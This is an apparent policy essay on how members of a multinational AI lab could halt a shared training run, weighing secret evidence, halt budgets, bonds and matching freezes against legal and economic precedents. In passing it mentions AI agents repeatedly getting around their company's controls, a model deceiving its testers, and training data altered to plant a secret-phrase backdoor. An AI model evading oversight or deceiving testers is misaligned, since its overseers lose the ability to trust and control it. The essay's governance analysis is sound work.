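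In a shared lab, the advocate would argue on behalf of the other eight members for restarting the run. The limit on communication could cause serious mistakes. For example, an engineer might know that some suspicious behaviour came from a harmless experiment, but the advocate couldn't describe the behaviour to the engineer to find out. The lab could let advocates ask broader questions, such as which experiments the engineers had run that month.

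### What everyone else should learn

The other members also need a summary specific enough to answer. In a case about Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, the European Union's Court of Justice set out what such a summary must contain. At the request of the United States, a UN committee put Kadi on its sanctions list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the Court annulled the freeze because nobody had told him the reasons for it. Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* notes that the Court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The UN committee released a summary of its reasons, and the EU kept Kadi on its own list.

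Kadi won again in 2013. In the judgment, which BAILII reproduces, the Court accepted that security could justify keeping evidence from him, but not from judges. If the authorities didn't produce the evidence, the judges would disregard any reason they couldn't confirm. They would also decide how far to trust evidence that Kadi had no chance to answer. The European Commission had never received anything beyond the UN summary, so it had nothing more to show the judges.

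The Court found four of the five reasons specific enough, but none had enough evidence behind it to keep Kadi on the list. The other reason, that he had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists, was too vague because it included no dates and no names for the firms or the extremists.

By the same standard, a member of a shared lab would have to say more than that it had reliable information that the run was unsafe. It could say, for example, that somebody had altered the training data in the third week of February to make the model obey a secret phrase. Engineers would then know where to look without knowing who had reported the change. A member that got its information from an ally might, like the Commission, have only a summary and no right to see more. It would then need to ask the ally to brief the reviewers directly.

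American criminal law has a more demanding test. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, prosecutors can ask to replace a secret document with a summary, or with a statement admitting the facts the document would tend to prove. When the defence wants to use the document at trial, the judge can accept the substitute only if it gives the defendant substantially the same ability to make a defence. If the judge refuses and the government still won't disclose the document, the judge can dismiss the charges.

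The government therefore bears the consequences of keeping its secret. In a shared lab, a member that refused to give reviewers an adequate substitute for secret evidence would have its halt lifted. The comparison is uncomfortable, though, because the members who wanted the evidence would then resume a run that might endanger everyone. The reviewers should run whatever tests they can before the chips restart.

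### Evidence that is dangerous to share

In 2011 two research teams reported mutations that let the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread among people. A US biosecurity advisory board feared that the papers would help someone make a dangerous virus. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* says the board advised publishing the conclusions without the data needed to repeat the experiments. One team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

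The board also wanted scientists who needed the missing details to get them, but there was no system for sharing them securely. The following March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers, along with new data and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board unanimously supported publishing one paper in full and voted 12–6 in favor of publishing the other after further changes. Both appeared by the end of June.

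All 18 voters had access to the paper, but they still disagreed. The majority thought the mutations it described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that the paper could soon help someone misuse the research. Members of a shared lab may also disagree after seeing the same secret evidence.

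The board gave its final advice about four months after the team received the first recommendations. At $10 million a day, a halt of that length would cost the nine-member lab about $1.2 billion. But reviewers of a halt have an easier task, because they can assess a dangerous transcript without deciding whether to publish it. The lab would need secure computers and specialists ready before the run, or it might lose days arranging access to the file.

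### What a state can judge alone

Some governments would prefer that no outsider review their security claims. World trade law lets a state take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including a war or other emergency in international relations. It also lets a state withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests.

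In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel ruled for the first time on how much a state can decide alone when it invokes the security exception. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting the passage of Ukrainian goods across Russian territory to Kazakhstan and other countries. The panel held that a state judges for itself whether its action is necessary and, in general, what its essential security interests are, but that a panel decides whether there was an emergency and whether the state acted during it.

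The state must also act in good faith. It has to describe its security interests, giving more detail the less the emergency resembles armed conflict. Its action must be a plausible way to protect those interests.

Russia disclosed very little, asking instead a "hypothetical question" about a country with unrest near a neighbour's border, refugees and sanctions. Its representative explained that this avoided introducing information Russia could not disclose. The panel considered the description just good enough because UN resolutions had publicly recognised an armed conflict, and it ruled in Russia's favour.

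The ruling shows how weak a plausibility test can be. Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that they were a direct response to the agreement but thought this only partly explained them. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, a study of the ruling, finds obvious economic motives for the restrictions and questions whether Russia acted in good faith.

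Later rulings have been less generous. IELP Blog's *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) reports that in December 2022 a panel rejected the American argument that a worldwide glut of steel was such an emergency. In March 2026 the United States proposed that panels should note a security claim without reviewing it. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reports that the Biden administration made a similar proposal in 2024 but stressed that affected countries could still seek compensating changes in trade terms.

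If a shared lab followed the American proposal, a member could block the run for as long as it liked just by mentioning national security. The 2019 test would suit the first day or two of a halt, because reviewers can apply it to a summary without reading anything secret. But almost any danger from an advanced AI model is plausible, and public records will seldom confirm it, so a longer halt needs evidence that somebody independent has checked.

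### A three-day limit

Kadi's case is a precedent for asking for more evidence as time passes. He was listed partly because in 1992 he had hired a man with alleged links to Osama bin Laden. The Court thought this might have justified putting him on the list in 2002 but could not, without further support, justify keeping him there in 2008.

In a shared lab, the chips would stop as usual, and the halting member would mark on its one-page justification what it had left out and why. By the end of the second day, it would have to show the originals to the cleared reviewers or give them a test to run. The reviewers would have until the end of the third day to check that the evidence existed and supported the summary, or that the test was sensible. If they accepted the evidence or the test, the halt would continue until the members voted on day 7. Otherwise, the run would resume.

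A member that refused to show anything could then waste $30 million instead of $70 million. The lab could also punish some lies more easily. If a member claimed to have an intercepted message and the reviewers found that no such message existed, the judges who later examined its motive would have strong evidence against the member. The judges shouldn't treat a refusal to share as proof of a lie, since the member might be protecting a real agent.

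The drawback is that a member might let an honest halt end to protect its source. Suppose the source is worth $200 million to the small member, which would bear 3% of a $100 billion disaster, or $3 billion. If showing the evidence would certainly expose the source, the member would show it only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 6.7%. At 1%, it would withhold the evidence and let the halt end, although the expected damage to everyone would be $1 billion.

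If careful reviewers kept the chance of exposing the source to 5%, showing them the evidence would cost the member $10 million on average. The member would then show it if the chance of disaster was above about 0.33%. The three-day limit is therefore reasonable only if governments trust the reviewers not to leak, and a single leak could lead every member to withhold its evidence.

### Members without intelligence agencies

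A small member may have no spies and nobody who can judge another government's secrets. *Into the Void* (2026), by South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, makes a similar objection to the American proposal at the WTO. It argues that a security exception that each state judges for itself would protect industrial policies in a way most developing countries couldn't use.

The three-day limit reduces this advantage, because a powerful member couldn't keep the run halted just by mentioning its intelligence service. A small member could still halt the run over the lab's own logs, which every member should be able to read. It could also ask the reviewers to test a suspicion it couldn't investigate itself. The special advocate would challenge other members' secret evidence on its behalf, and the lab could let the members without large intelligence services choose the advocate.

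Small states have joined this kind of arrangement before. Costa Rica agreed to share classified information with the UN Ombudsperson in 2011, before Germany or France did, and Liechtenstein followed in 2012. But a state that agrees to share secrets may not have any useful ones, and neither country gained the right to read what the others shared.

Large members would keep one advantage, because they could privately brief their allies and win the three votes needed to extend a halt, while a small member might have nothing to show anyone. The lab could require a member that shows secret evidence to another government to show it to the reviewers as well. But nobody could reliably detect a private briefing between allies, so the rule would depend partly on their honesty.

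## Should each member have a limited number of halts?

A strict limit on halts would be a mistake, because a member that had used them all could not stop the next real danger. The lab should instead count only the halts that the other members reject. A member with several rejections should keep its halt right, but its next halt should be easier for the others to cancel.

A halt budget is still tempting because it works without anyone judging motives. If each member had two 14-day halts a year, the small member in the nine-state example could idle the run for at most 28 days a year. That member would also have to choose when to use its halts, and economists have shown that such choices can reveal how much people care.

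### Votes that members can save

In an ordinary majority vote, a member that cares strongly about a decision has no more influence than one that barely cares. In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposed letting committee members save their votes, so that someone who abstains at one meeting can cast two votes at the next. She was thinking of the European Union, where a country should have more influence when a fundamental interest is at stake, in exchange for some of its later influence.

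Her simplest example has two voters and two meetings, and each voter gets one new vote per meeting. How much a voter cares about each decision is a random number between 0 and 1, and nobody knows the second number at the first meeting. If both meetings matter equally, a voter does best by voting at the first meeting only if its first number is above 0.5, and otherwise saving the vote. Each voter then wins more often on the decision it cares about more. Both voters still gain on average if they misjudge the cut-off, unless they always vote or always save.

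Halts could work the same way. A member with unlimited halts might order one over a slight worry, but with only two a year, it would save them for something serious.

*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested the idea on 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. In groups of two, three or six, the students voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each had one vote per proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals. A computer privately told each student what a proposal was worth to them, from −100 to 100, with a negative number if they wanted it to fail. They earned that amount if the vote went their way. Most sessions repeated this 30 times, with new groups each time.

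The researchers measured how much of the possible gain each group captured. A group scored 0% if it did no better than tossing a coin whenever its members disagreed, and 100% if it always chose the side with more at stake in total. Compared with one vote per proposal, storable votes raised the score by 38 percentage points in groups of two and by 4 points in groups of six, but lowered it by 3 points in groups of three. Three ordinary votes can't tie, so groups of three had less to gain. Storable votes could also hurt these groups, because a student with leftover votes could outvote the other two on the last proposal without caring much about it.

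Few students found the best cut-offs. But nearly all usually cast more votes when more was at stake, and that was enough to produce almost exactly the gains and losses the theory predicted.

A halt is much more powerful than a saved vote, because the member who calls it wins at first however strongly the other eight object. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) found that a minority that saves its votes wins only when it cares strongly and the majority cares weakly.

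When halts are limited, using one also shows how much a member wants to stop the run, but not why. The small member may most want to delay a competitor by two weeks, and would then use a halt to do it. That would be a proper use of a vote in Casella's committee, where members may want whatever they like, but in a shared lab it is a pretextual halt.

### When a budget makes people honest

Jackson and Sonnenschein proved a more general result in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). Suppose a group faces the same kind of decision many times, and everyone knows how often each preference should occur. If a member is expected to care strongly about a quarter of the decisions, it must report strong preferences on exactly a quarter of them. Exaggerating its interest in one decision then means understating its interest in another. As the number of decisions grows, the outcome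 approaches what the group would choose if it knew everyone's true preferences, without any payments between members.

Jackson and Sonnenschein cite an earlier example that is closer to a halt budget, since it limits claims of bad luck and a halt is a similar claim. In 1982 Robert Townsend studied someone with an unpredictable income who shares the risk with a partner. The partner pays out in bad years, so the person is tempted to claim that every year is bad. Limiting the number of claims removes most of that temptation.

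The limit works less well when someone has more bad years than allotted claims, because the budget then forces them to report falsely. But the share of forced errors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions would cut it to about a tenth.

*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one point in the original paper, because one forced lie can lead to another. Suppose someone must report A, B and C once each, but the true answers are A, A and B. They could report A, C and B, which contains one lie. But if answering C to the second question would be very bad for them, they would rather answer B there. That leaves only C for the third question, which is a second lie. The paper's main result still holds after the correction.

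Budgets can work well with a realistic number of cases. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) considers a doctor who prescribes one of three drugs to each of 200 patients under a quota for each drug. On average, at most 10% of the patients get the wrong drug. If the doctor has very many patients and the quota underestimates the need for one drug by one percentage point, fewer than 2% get the wrong drug.

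### Why danger doesn't fit

A shared lab may see only one serious danger a year, which is too few for luck to average out as it does over 200 patients. Nobody knows how often dangers will arise, either. If the founders expect one danger a year, they might allow two halts. But if the true average is two dangers a year, about 32% of years will have three or more.

Dangers may also come in clusters, because one flaw in a model or its safeguards can cause several incidents. OpenAI's agents got around its controls repeatedly between May and September 2026. Suppose that dangers still average one a year but arrive three at a time, about once every three years. Then 28% of years would have at least three dangers, and a budget of two halts would leave none for at least a third of all dangers.

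A member with a limited number of halts must decide whether to use one without knowing what dangers will come later. A teacher who may give only ten top grades doesn't have this problem, because the whole class has taken the exam before the teacher picks the ten best students. If a government is allowed two halts a year and uses its second in March, it can't halt the lab again until January, even if a worse danger arises in October.

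The theory also lets a good result on one decision make up for a bad result on another. But if a lab stopped two dangers and missed a third that was catastrophic, the two successes would do little to offset the harm.

Finally, Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that what one member knows doesn't affect what the others want. But if the small member has evidence that a model is deceiving its testers, the other eight should want to stop too. When what members want depends on each other's information, near-honesty is still one possible outcome, but the group may settle into much less honest behaviour.

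### Juries, tennis and football

American federal courts limit how many prospective jurors each side can remove without giving a reason. In most felony trials, the prosecution can remove six and the defence ten. If the death penalty is possible, each side can remove twenty. Apart from the ban on racial discrimination under *Batson*, lawyers can use these challenges much as they like, but a lawyer who runs out may have to accept a juror who seems hostile.

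But lawyers can also remove any number of jurors "for cause", by convincing the judge that a person can't be impartial. So federal courts limit only the objections that lawyers don't have to justify. A shared lab would do the equivalent by not counting confirmed halts toward a member's limit.

Tennis refunds successful challenges in the same way. When cameras could check an umpire's line calls, players lost a challenge only if they were wrong. Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012), in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, studied 2,008 challenges from men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008, when most tournaments allowed two wrong challenges per set. Players were right 38% of the time.

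Players made 18% of these challenges with only one left and were right in 39% of those cases, so on average they were no more selective with their last challenge. But this average combines challenges made at different times, and a last challenge is worth a lot early in a set and almost nothing at the end. After accounting for this, the researchers found that players challenged more freely when saving a challenge was worth less and when the point was more important.

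Overall, players got 97% of the benefit of perfect timing, though they challenged slightly too little. Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?* reports that men at one Australian Open made fewer than 1.5 challenges each per set, although they could be wrong three times. According to the University of Sussex (2008), one top-ten player made seven challenges in 15 tournaments, while another made 52. Governments might differ just as much, and a cautious one could save its halts for a greater danger that never came.

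Coaches in the National Football League, the main American professional league, get fewer challenges back when they succeed. A coach has two challenges and, since 2024, earns a third if either succeeds, up to a maximum of three. If a challenge fails, the team also loses a timeout, one of its few chances to stop the clock. In the last two minutes of each half, officials decide what to review, so coaches can't use up spare challenges at the end of a close game.

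Tennis can easily give a player back a successful challenge because camera review settles the call in under 30 seconds and everybody accepts the result. In a shared lab, the eight governments paying for the idle chips would have to decide whether a halt was justified, and they would sometimes be wrong.

### Two halts a year

Suppose each member of the nine-state lab has two halts a year, and real dangers arrive independently at an average of one a year. To keep the example simple, only the small member ever notices them. The chance of three or more dangers in a year is

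1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2) = 0.08, or 8%.

Over many years, about one danger in ten would arrive after the member had spent both halts.

Refunds almost eliminate this problem. Suppose a halt counts against the budget only if the other members reject it, and they wrongly reject 5% of justified halts. Such errors average 0.05 a year, so the chance that they use up the budget is

1 − e^(−0.05) × (1 + 0.05) = 0.0012, or about 0.1%.

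Five percent may be optimistic, because members in the earlier voting example rejected about 10% of justified halts even with a review panel's advice. That rate would raise the figure to about 0.5%. The calculation also treats the errors as independent, but members who misunderstand a new kind of danger once may well misunderstand it again a month later.

More importantly, these figures leave out honest false alarms. If the small member also orders one mistaken halt a year in good faith, and the others reject every such halt, rejections use up its budget in 28% of years instead of 0.1%. The table shows how many real dangers would then arise when the member had no halts left.

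| What counts against the budget | No honest false alarms | One honest false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every halt | 10% | 27% |
| Every halt that the other members reject | 0.04% | 11% |
| Every halt that reviewers judge abusive, if they misjudge 5% of honest halts | 0.04% | 0.2% |

One honest false alarm a year therefore cancels out the benefit of restoring confirmed halts to a member's allowance. A lab could avoid this by counting only abusive halts against the allowance. But finding out whether a halt was abusive takes weeks, and an allowance loses its main advantage if it has to wait for a judgment of motive.

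### Spending, trading and taking turns

If a budget of halts expires at the end of the year, a member gives up less by using a halt on a pretext later in the year. In an earlier example, an honest halt over a 1% chance of disaster was worth about $26 million to the small member. Suppose the member receives such a warning once a year on average and has one halt left. On 1 July there is a 39% chance of another warning before the year ends, so keeping the halt is worth about $10 million. By 1 December the chance is 8% and keeping the halt is worth about $2 million. A pretext that gained the member $50 million would be worth a halt on either date. A member that never expects to halt for safety gives up nothing by using a halt on a pretext, so a budget restrains honest members more than dishonest ones.

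The lab could remove the year-end rush with a rolling period, in which a halt used on 1 March would become available again on the following 1 March. No halt would then expire unused, but the member would no longer get its full allowance back each January. If the member raised one honest false alarm a year and every rejected halt counted against its limit, the share of dangers that arose when it had no halts left would rise from 11% to 21%.

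Members shouldn't be able to save halts from year to year the way Casella's voters save votes. If they could, the small member could have ten halts after five years of using none, enough to idle the run for 140 days at a cost of $1.4 billion.

Letting members trade halts would be worse than letting them save halts. Casella argues that saving votes is better than trading them, because traders form coalitions and anyone who can't find a trading partner loses influence. But when a member spends its saved votes, everyone else gains influence over later decisions. The lab's nine members would have 18 halts a year between them, and a member that bought them all could idle the run for 252 days.

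Even if members were banned from trading halts, one could still order a halt as a favour to an ally. The rule against repeat halts on the same evidence would prevent some of these favours, but two members could still take turns ordering halts on different grounds. A single limit shared by the whole lab would stop this, but one member could then use up everyone's halts.

### Making repeated halts easier to cancel

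Instead of limiting the number of halts, the lab could require more of a member whose recent halts the others had rejected. Every halt would still stop the chips just as quickly, no matter how many the member had already called.

Under the timetable described earlier, seven of the other eight members can cancel a halt within 12 hours. If a member has had two halts rejected in the past year, six votes could be enough to cancel its next one. After three rejections, five votes could be enough. The table assumes, as for the earlier 12-hour vote, that each of the eight has a 50% chance of being convinced by a real danger and a 20% chance by a pretext.

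| The member's rejected halts in the past 12 months | Votes needed to cancel the next one | Justified halts cancelled | Pretexts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 7 of 8 | 4% | 50% |
| Two | 6 of 8 | 14% | 20% |
| Three or more | 5 of 8 | 36% | 6% |

When a member has two rejections, a strict budget would prevent all of their justified halts, while this rule would cancel 14% of them. With one honest false alarm a year, the rule's stricter votes would cancel about 5 more in every 100 justified halts, and a strict budget over the same rolling period would prevent 21.

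After two rejections, the lab could also require the member's one-page justification sooner, perhaps within six hours instead of 24, so that the others could read it before they voted. The page would have to explain how the new concern differed from the rejected ones. The lab shouldn't demand proof of danger, however many false alarms the member has raised, because that would repeat the mistake NASA made before the Challenger launch.

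This approach is hardest on a member that is right about something nobody else understands yet. A government that had halted a run over agent traffic like OpenAI's in May 2026 might have lost the vote, then halted again over new traffic in June and lost again. By July, when the cause became clear, it would have faced the stricter vote. The lab should therefore erase a rejection as soon as evidence shows that the halt was justified.

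## Should the halting member pay?

A member should have to pay only if independent judges find that it abused its halt right. Charging for every halt would discourage small members from stopping runs that the whole group should want to stop. The lab should collect deposits from members before a run begins, because a government that loses a case may refuse to pay. It should also require a member that halts the shared run to pause similar training at home, so that members have much less reason to halt a run on a pretext.

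### Four kinds of charge

A lab could charge a flat fee for each halt, or make the halting member pay the full cost of the delay. It could hold a refundable bond, which the member loses only under conditions written into the charter. Or it could penalize the member afterwards, and only for proven abuse.

The earlier danger has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The small member's expected loss is $30 million, but the members' joint expected loss is $1 billion. That is more than the $140 million cost of a 14-day halt, so the group should want one.

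With no charge, the small member would order the halt, because it would bear 3% of the cost to avoid 3% of the damage. A halt would become worthwhile for it at a 0.14% chance of disaster, the same threshold as for the group. So an honest member doesn't need a charge to make it take the cost seriously. A charge is useful only to offset what a dishonest member gains outside the lab.

If the small member had to pay the full $140 million, it would let the run continue, because halting would avoid an expected loss of only $30 million. It would halt only if it put the chance of disaster above 4.7%. The full cost is too much to charge a member that receives 3% of the benefit.

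A flat fee fails for a similar reason. A fee would have to exceed $50 million to deter the pretext in the earlier example, and that would also deter the honest halt, which is worth only about $26 million to the member.

The numbers improve a great deal if the member loses its money only when judges find abuse. Suppose they wrongly find it in 2% of honest cases and detect 60% of pretexts. With $140 million at stake, the expected charge is

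0.02 × $140 million = $2.8 million for an honest halt, and

0.60 × $140 million = $84 million for a pretext.

| Charge | Lowest chance of disaster at which the small member halts honestly | Its average result from a pretext worth $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | Gains $50 million |
| Flat fee of $10 million | 0.47% | Gains $40 million |
| Flat fee of $60 million | 2.1% | Loses $10 million |
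| Full cost of the delay | 4.7% | Loses $86 million |
| $140 million, lost only for abuse | 0.23% | Loses $34 million |

A bond and a later penalty give the same result here as long as the member pays. Any amount between about $83 million and $1.3 billion would deter this pretext without deterring the honest halt, so the lab wouldn't need to set the figure precisely.

It would need accurate judges, though, and an error rate of 2% may be optimistic. If they mistook 10% of honest halts for pretexts, the small member would halt only for dangers above 0.61%. If they detected a third of pretexts instead of 60%, the expected charge would be about $47 million, and halting on a pretext would be profitable again.

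### Paying for a mistake or for a lie

American courts already use bonds when they stop something before they know who is right. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally requires anyone seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that stops another party's conduct before trial, to provide security. The money covers the other party's costs and damages if the injunction turns out to have been wrong.

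Someone who asks for an injunction can lose the bond even if they were honest. A shared lab that copied this rule would take the small member's bond whenever the danger turned out not to exist. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the member would lose the bond 99 times in 100, so on average it would cost them almost as much as paying for the delay outright.

Judges often avoid this problem by setting a low bond. In *Friends of the Earth v. Brinegar* (1975), a district court required a $4.5 million bond from an environmental group that wanted to stop an airport expansion, and an appeals court cut it to $1,000. Many appeals courts let judges waive the bond, especially for people who are poor or who sue in the public interest, though some are much stricter. A low bond lets such people go to court, but it leaves the other side with little or no compensation, because the bond usually limits what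 it can recover.

A shared lab's charter should fix the amount in advance. If members had to settle it case by case, the halting member would always say that it was acting for the public, the other eight would ask for the full cost of the delay, and they would be arguing during an emergency. The charter should also apply the same rule to every member, since Rule 65(c) exempts the federal government and the largest states in a lab might expect similar treatment.

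Another part of American law comes closer to charging only for abuse. Each side in a lawsuit normally pays only its own lawyers, even if it loses, but a court can order a party that acted in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a television station's owner pay all of his opponent's legal fees, almost $1 million, because he had tried to defeat the claim through delay, expense and harassment.

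### Florida's loser-pays rule

Between 1980 and 1985, Florida made the losing side in medical malpractice cases pay the winner's legal fees. The state wanted to reduce weak claims, and the rule seems to have done so. *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995) found that patients won more often at trial under the rule and received larger awards and settlements. Hughes and Snyder concluded that the claims had become stronger on average.

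*Greater Justice, Lower Cost* (Gryphon, 2008) reports that patients dropped 54% of lawsuits after an initial exchange of evidence, up from 44%, and that the share that went to trial halved. Gryphon wrote it for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, and argues in it for adopting the rule across the United States.

The main difficulty with the Florida evidence is that researchers see jury awards only for cases that go to trial and settlement amounts only for cases that settle. A rule that changes which cases settle will therefore change the average award and the average settlement, even if it doesn't affect the quality of claims. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, object that Hughes and Snyder's correction for this depends on strong statistical assumptions, and instead calculate the range of effects that would fit the data under extreme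 assumptions about how cases were sorted between trial and settlement.

In this draft, the median jury award still rose under the rule, and so did the average settlement. Helland and Yoon couldn't detect a clear change in the defence's legal costs, and their findings on settlements did not hold under the most extreme assumptions in a more complicated version of the test. The abstract of the published version, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, includes only the rise in settlements. So the rule probably improved the claims, but it is hard to say by how much.

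A simple model in the draft shows why the rule would be dangerous in a shared lab. Suppose a patient has a probability P of winning an award J, and a trial would cost the patient C₁ and the doctor C₂. If each side pays its own lawyers, the trial is worth PJ − C₁ to the patient. If the loser pays for both, it is worth

PJ − (1 − P)(C₁ + C₂).

The patient does better under the loser-pays rule only if P is greater than C₂/(C₁ + C₂). When both sides spend the same, the patient needs a better than even chance of winning.

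The rule therefore discourages people who are likely to be wrong, whether or not they are honest. That may be acceptable in a malpractice case, where a claim with a 1% chance of success mostly wastes people's time. But a halt over a 1% chance of disaster is worth about seven times what it costs the nine-member lab, even though the member that orders it expects to be wrong.

Florida's doctors had campaigned for the rule, but by 1985 they wanted the state to repeal it. Their association claimed the rule had greatly increased legal spending, and in 1983 a doctor's bill of several million dollars for a patient's lawyers made national news. Large members of a lab might likewise support high charges because they expect small members to pay them, then regret it when they want to halt a run themselves.

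### When a fine becomes a price

A small charge could even make halts made on a pretext more common. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children when parents were late. After four weeks of counting late pickups, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes after closing time. The other four centres introduced no fine.

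Late arrivals at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week to about 16 while the fine was in force. When the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, late arrivals did not fall and averaged about 19 a week in the final month. At the other four centres, they stayed at around 8 to 10 a week throughout.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, both of which fit the data. Parents may have been afraid of some unknown consequence, such as losing their child's place, until they learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have stopped feeling that they were imposing on a teacher's kindness and started to see the extra time as a service they could buy, which was cheap compared with a babysitter at 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

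The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein looked into how the researchers had collected the data and questioned their reliability. According to passages quoted in a blog post, *Revenge of the Game Theorist*, nobody had tried to check the research assistants' records, and he was not allowed to speak to the teachers.

Gneezy and Rustichini then ran the study again at ten centres and arranged that Rubinstein could call the managers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), a short summary of the results, reports that lateness again rose when the fine began and did not fall when it ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most.

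Later online surveys described a similar day-care centre and asked people what they would do. Contrary to the Haifa result, respondents said they would be late less often if there was a fine, and would go back to their old habits once it ended. People may not act as they say they would, but the surveys are a reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

Gneezy and Rustichini think a large enough fine would work. For a shared lab, the danger is too small a charge. With a flat fee of $10 million, the small member could buy a two-week delay for a fifth of what it was worth and truthfully tell the others that it had paid what the charter required. A finding of abuse is harder to treat as a price, because the government has to pay and its partners also learn that it lied.

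### Who gets the money

If the other eight members shared a forfeited bond of $140 million in proportion to their stakes, a member with a 20% stake would receive about $29 million, slightly more than the halt cost it. A government in that position shouldn't decide whether the halt was abusive, since it could recover its whole loss by voting yes. The judges who examine motive should decide, and neither their pay nor the lab's budget should depend on the outcome.

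Even with independent judges, members who expected to share the money would still have a reason to accuse each other and present the evidence unfairly. Sending the money to an outside fund would remove that reason, but paying it to the lab would not, because the members would then have to contribute less themselves.

Experiments conflict on whether this would weaken the deterrent. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who didn't do it left extra work for a partner. Having to compensate the partner made no difference to average performance. More selfish people did the task more often, but people who cared about others did it less often, apparently because they felt that paying made up for not doing it. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, these people became more likely to do the task.

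By contrast, *Fines versus Damages* (Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach, 2020) found that people spent significantly more to make an accident less likely when they would have to pay the victim than when they would have to pay a charity. In the experiment, an accident cost the victim 300 points, and the person who caused it paid 270. When the experimenters shared the fines among all the participants, there was no detectable difference in spending from when the victim was paid.

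People may mind a fine less when it does some good, but a finance ministry is unlikely to feel that way about $140 million. The conflict of interest therefore seems more serious. The fund should have no connection with the halting member's own causes or laboratories.

### Rich and poor members

A uniform bond would deter honest halts most among the members with the smallest stakes. With a $140 million bond, a member with a 40% stake would halt for any danger above 0.15%, but one with a 1% stake would wait until the danger reached 0.42%.

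Scaling the bond to each member's stake fixes this. If the small member deposited $140 million for its 3%, a member with 40% would deposit about $1.9 billion and a member with 1% about $47 million. All of them would then halt at the same level of danger, 0.23%. The larger bond also suits a large state better, because an expected charge of $84 million might not deter it if delaying the shared model was worth a billion dollars to its own companies.

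A member's gain from halting on a pretext depends on its national laboratory as well as its stake. The bond for a 1% stake would deter such halts when the gain is up to $28 million, but a rich country with a small stake and a strong laboratory could gain far more. The shared lab could add a second part to the bond, based on how much the member's national laboratories spend on training. A member with no such laboratory would pay only the part based on its stake.

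Scaling the payment to national income would better reflect what each government can afford, and might be a sensible way to cap what poor members pay. But it would not tie the payment to the value of an honest halt or the gain from a dishonest one.

Even a refundable deposit would cost a poor government money. If it borrowed $140 million at 10% interest and the deposit earned 4%, it would lose $8.4 million a year, twice its share of the cost of a 14-day halt. It could pledge part of its stake in the lab instead of cash. A richer member shouldn't guarantee the deposit, because it could threaten to withdraw the guarantee if the poorer member halted a run.

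### States that refuse to pay

Higher charges are also harder to collect. *Fines, Non-Payment, and Revenues* (Traxler and Dušek, 2023) estimates that a 10% increase in a speeding fine reduces the share of drivers who pay on time by 1.2 percentage points. The effect is small, but drivers who don't pay face courts and police, and a state in a shared lab may face neither.

If there were a 50% chance that the small member would refuse to pay a penalty, its expected charge for halting on a pretext would fall from $84 million to $42 million, and a pretext that gained it $50 million would be profitable. A bond solves this if someone else already holds the money, so the members should deposit it with an outside bank before the run starts. Asking for it when a member orders a halt would delay the emergency stop.

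The lab could also deduct a penalty from whatever it owes the member. In 2021 the European Union's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €500,000 a day until it stopped mining coal at Turów. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission withheld about €68.5 million from its EU funds. A shared lab could similarly withhold revenue or computing time, if the member's share was worth more than the penalty.

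A member that had lost its bond would then have to replace it. If it refused, it could halt work on a pretext again without losing any money, but taking away its halt right for not paying could leave a real danger unreported. Suspending some of its votes would be safer. Similarly, a state that owes the United Nations at least two years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly decides that the failure to pay is beyond the state's control.

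A suspended member should keep its vote on other members' halts. In the earlier example, where three of the other eight members had to confirm a halt, they confirmed 95% of justified halts. If only seven could vote and three votes were still required, they would confirm 90%. The suspended member could instead lose its votes on budgets, appointments and the location of data centres. Those votes matter more to a member that halts runs to bargain, and a large state would miss them more than a small one.

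### A matching freeze

A lab could also require any member that halts the shared run to stop comparable training in its own country until the halt ends. A 14-day halt would then delay both the shared model and the member's national model by two weeks. A member that called a halt to help its national laboratory would gain no advantage over the shared lab and would lose two weeks relative to other developers.

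Unlike a penalty, the freeze doesn't require anyone to judge the member's motive. It starts on the day of the halt and gets longer if the halt does. A poor country with no advanced laboratory loses nothing. An honest government may even want the freeze, because a fault in the shared model could also exist in a national model trained by similar methods.

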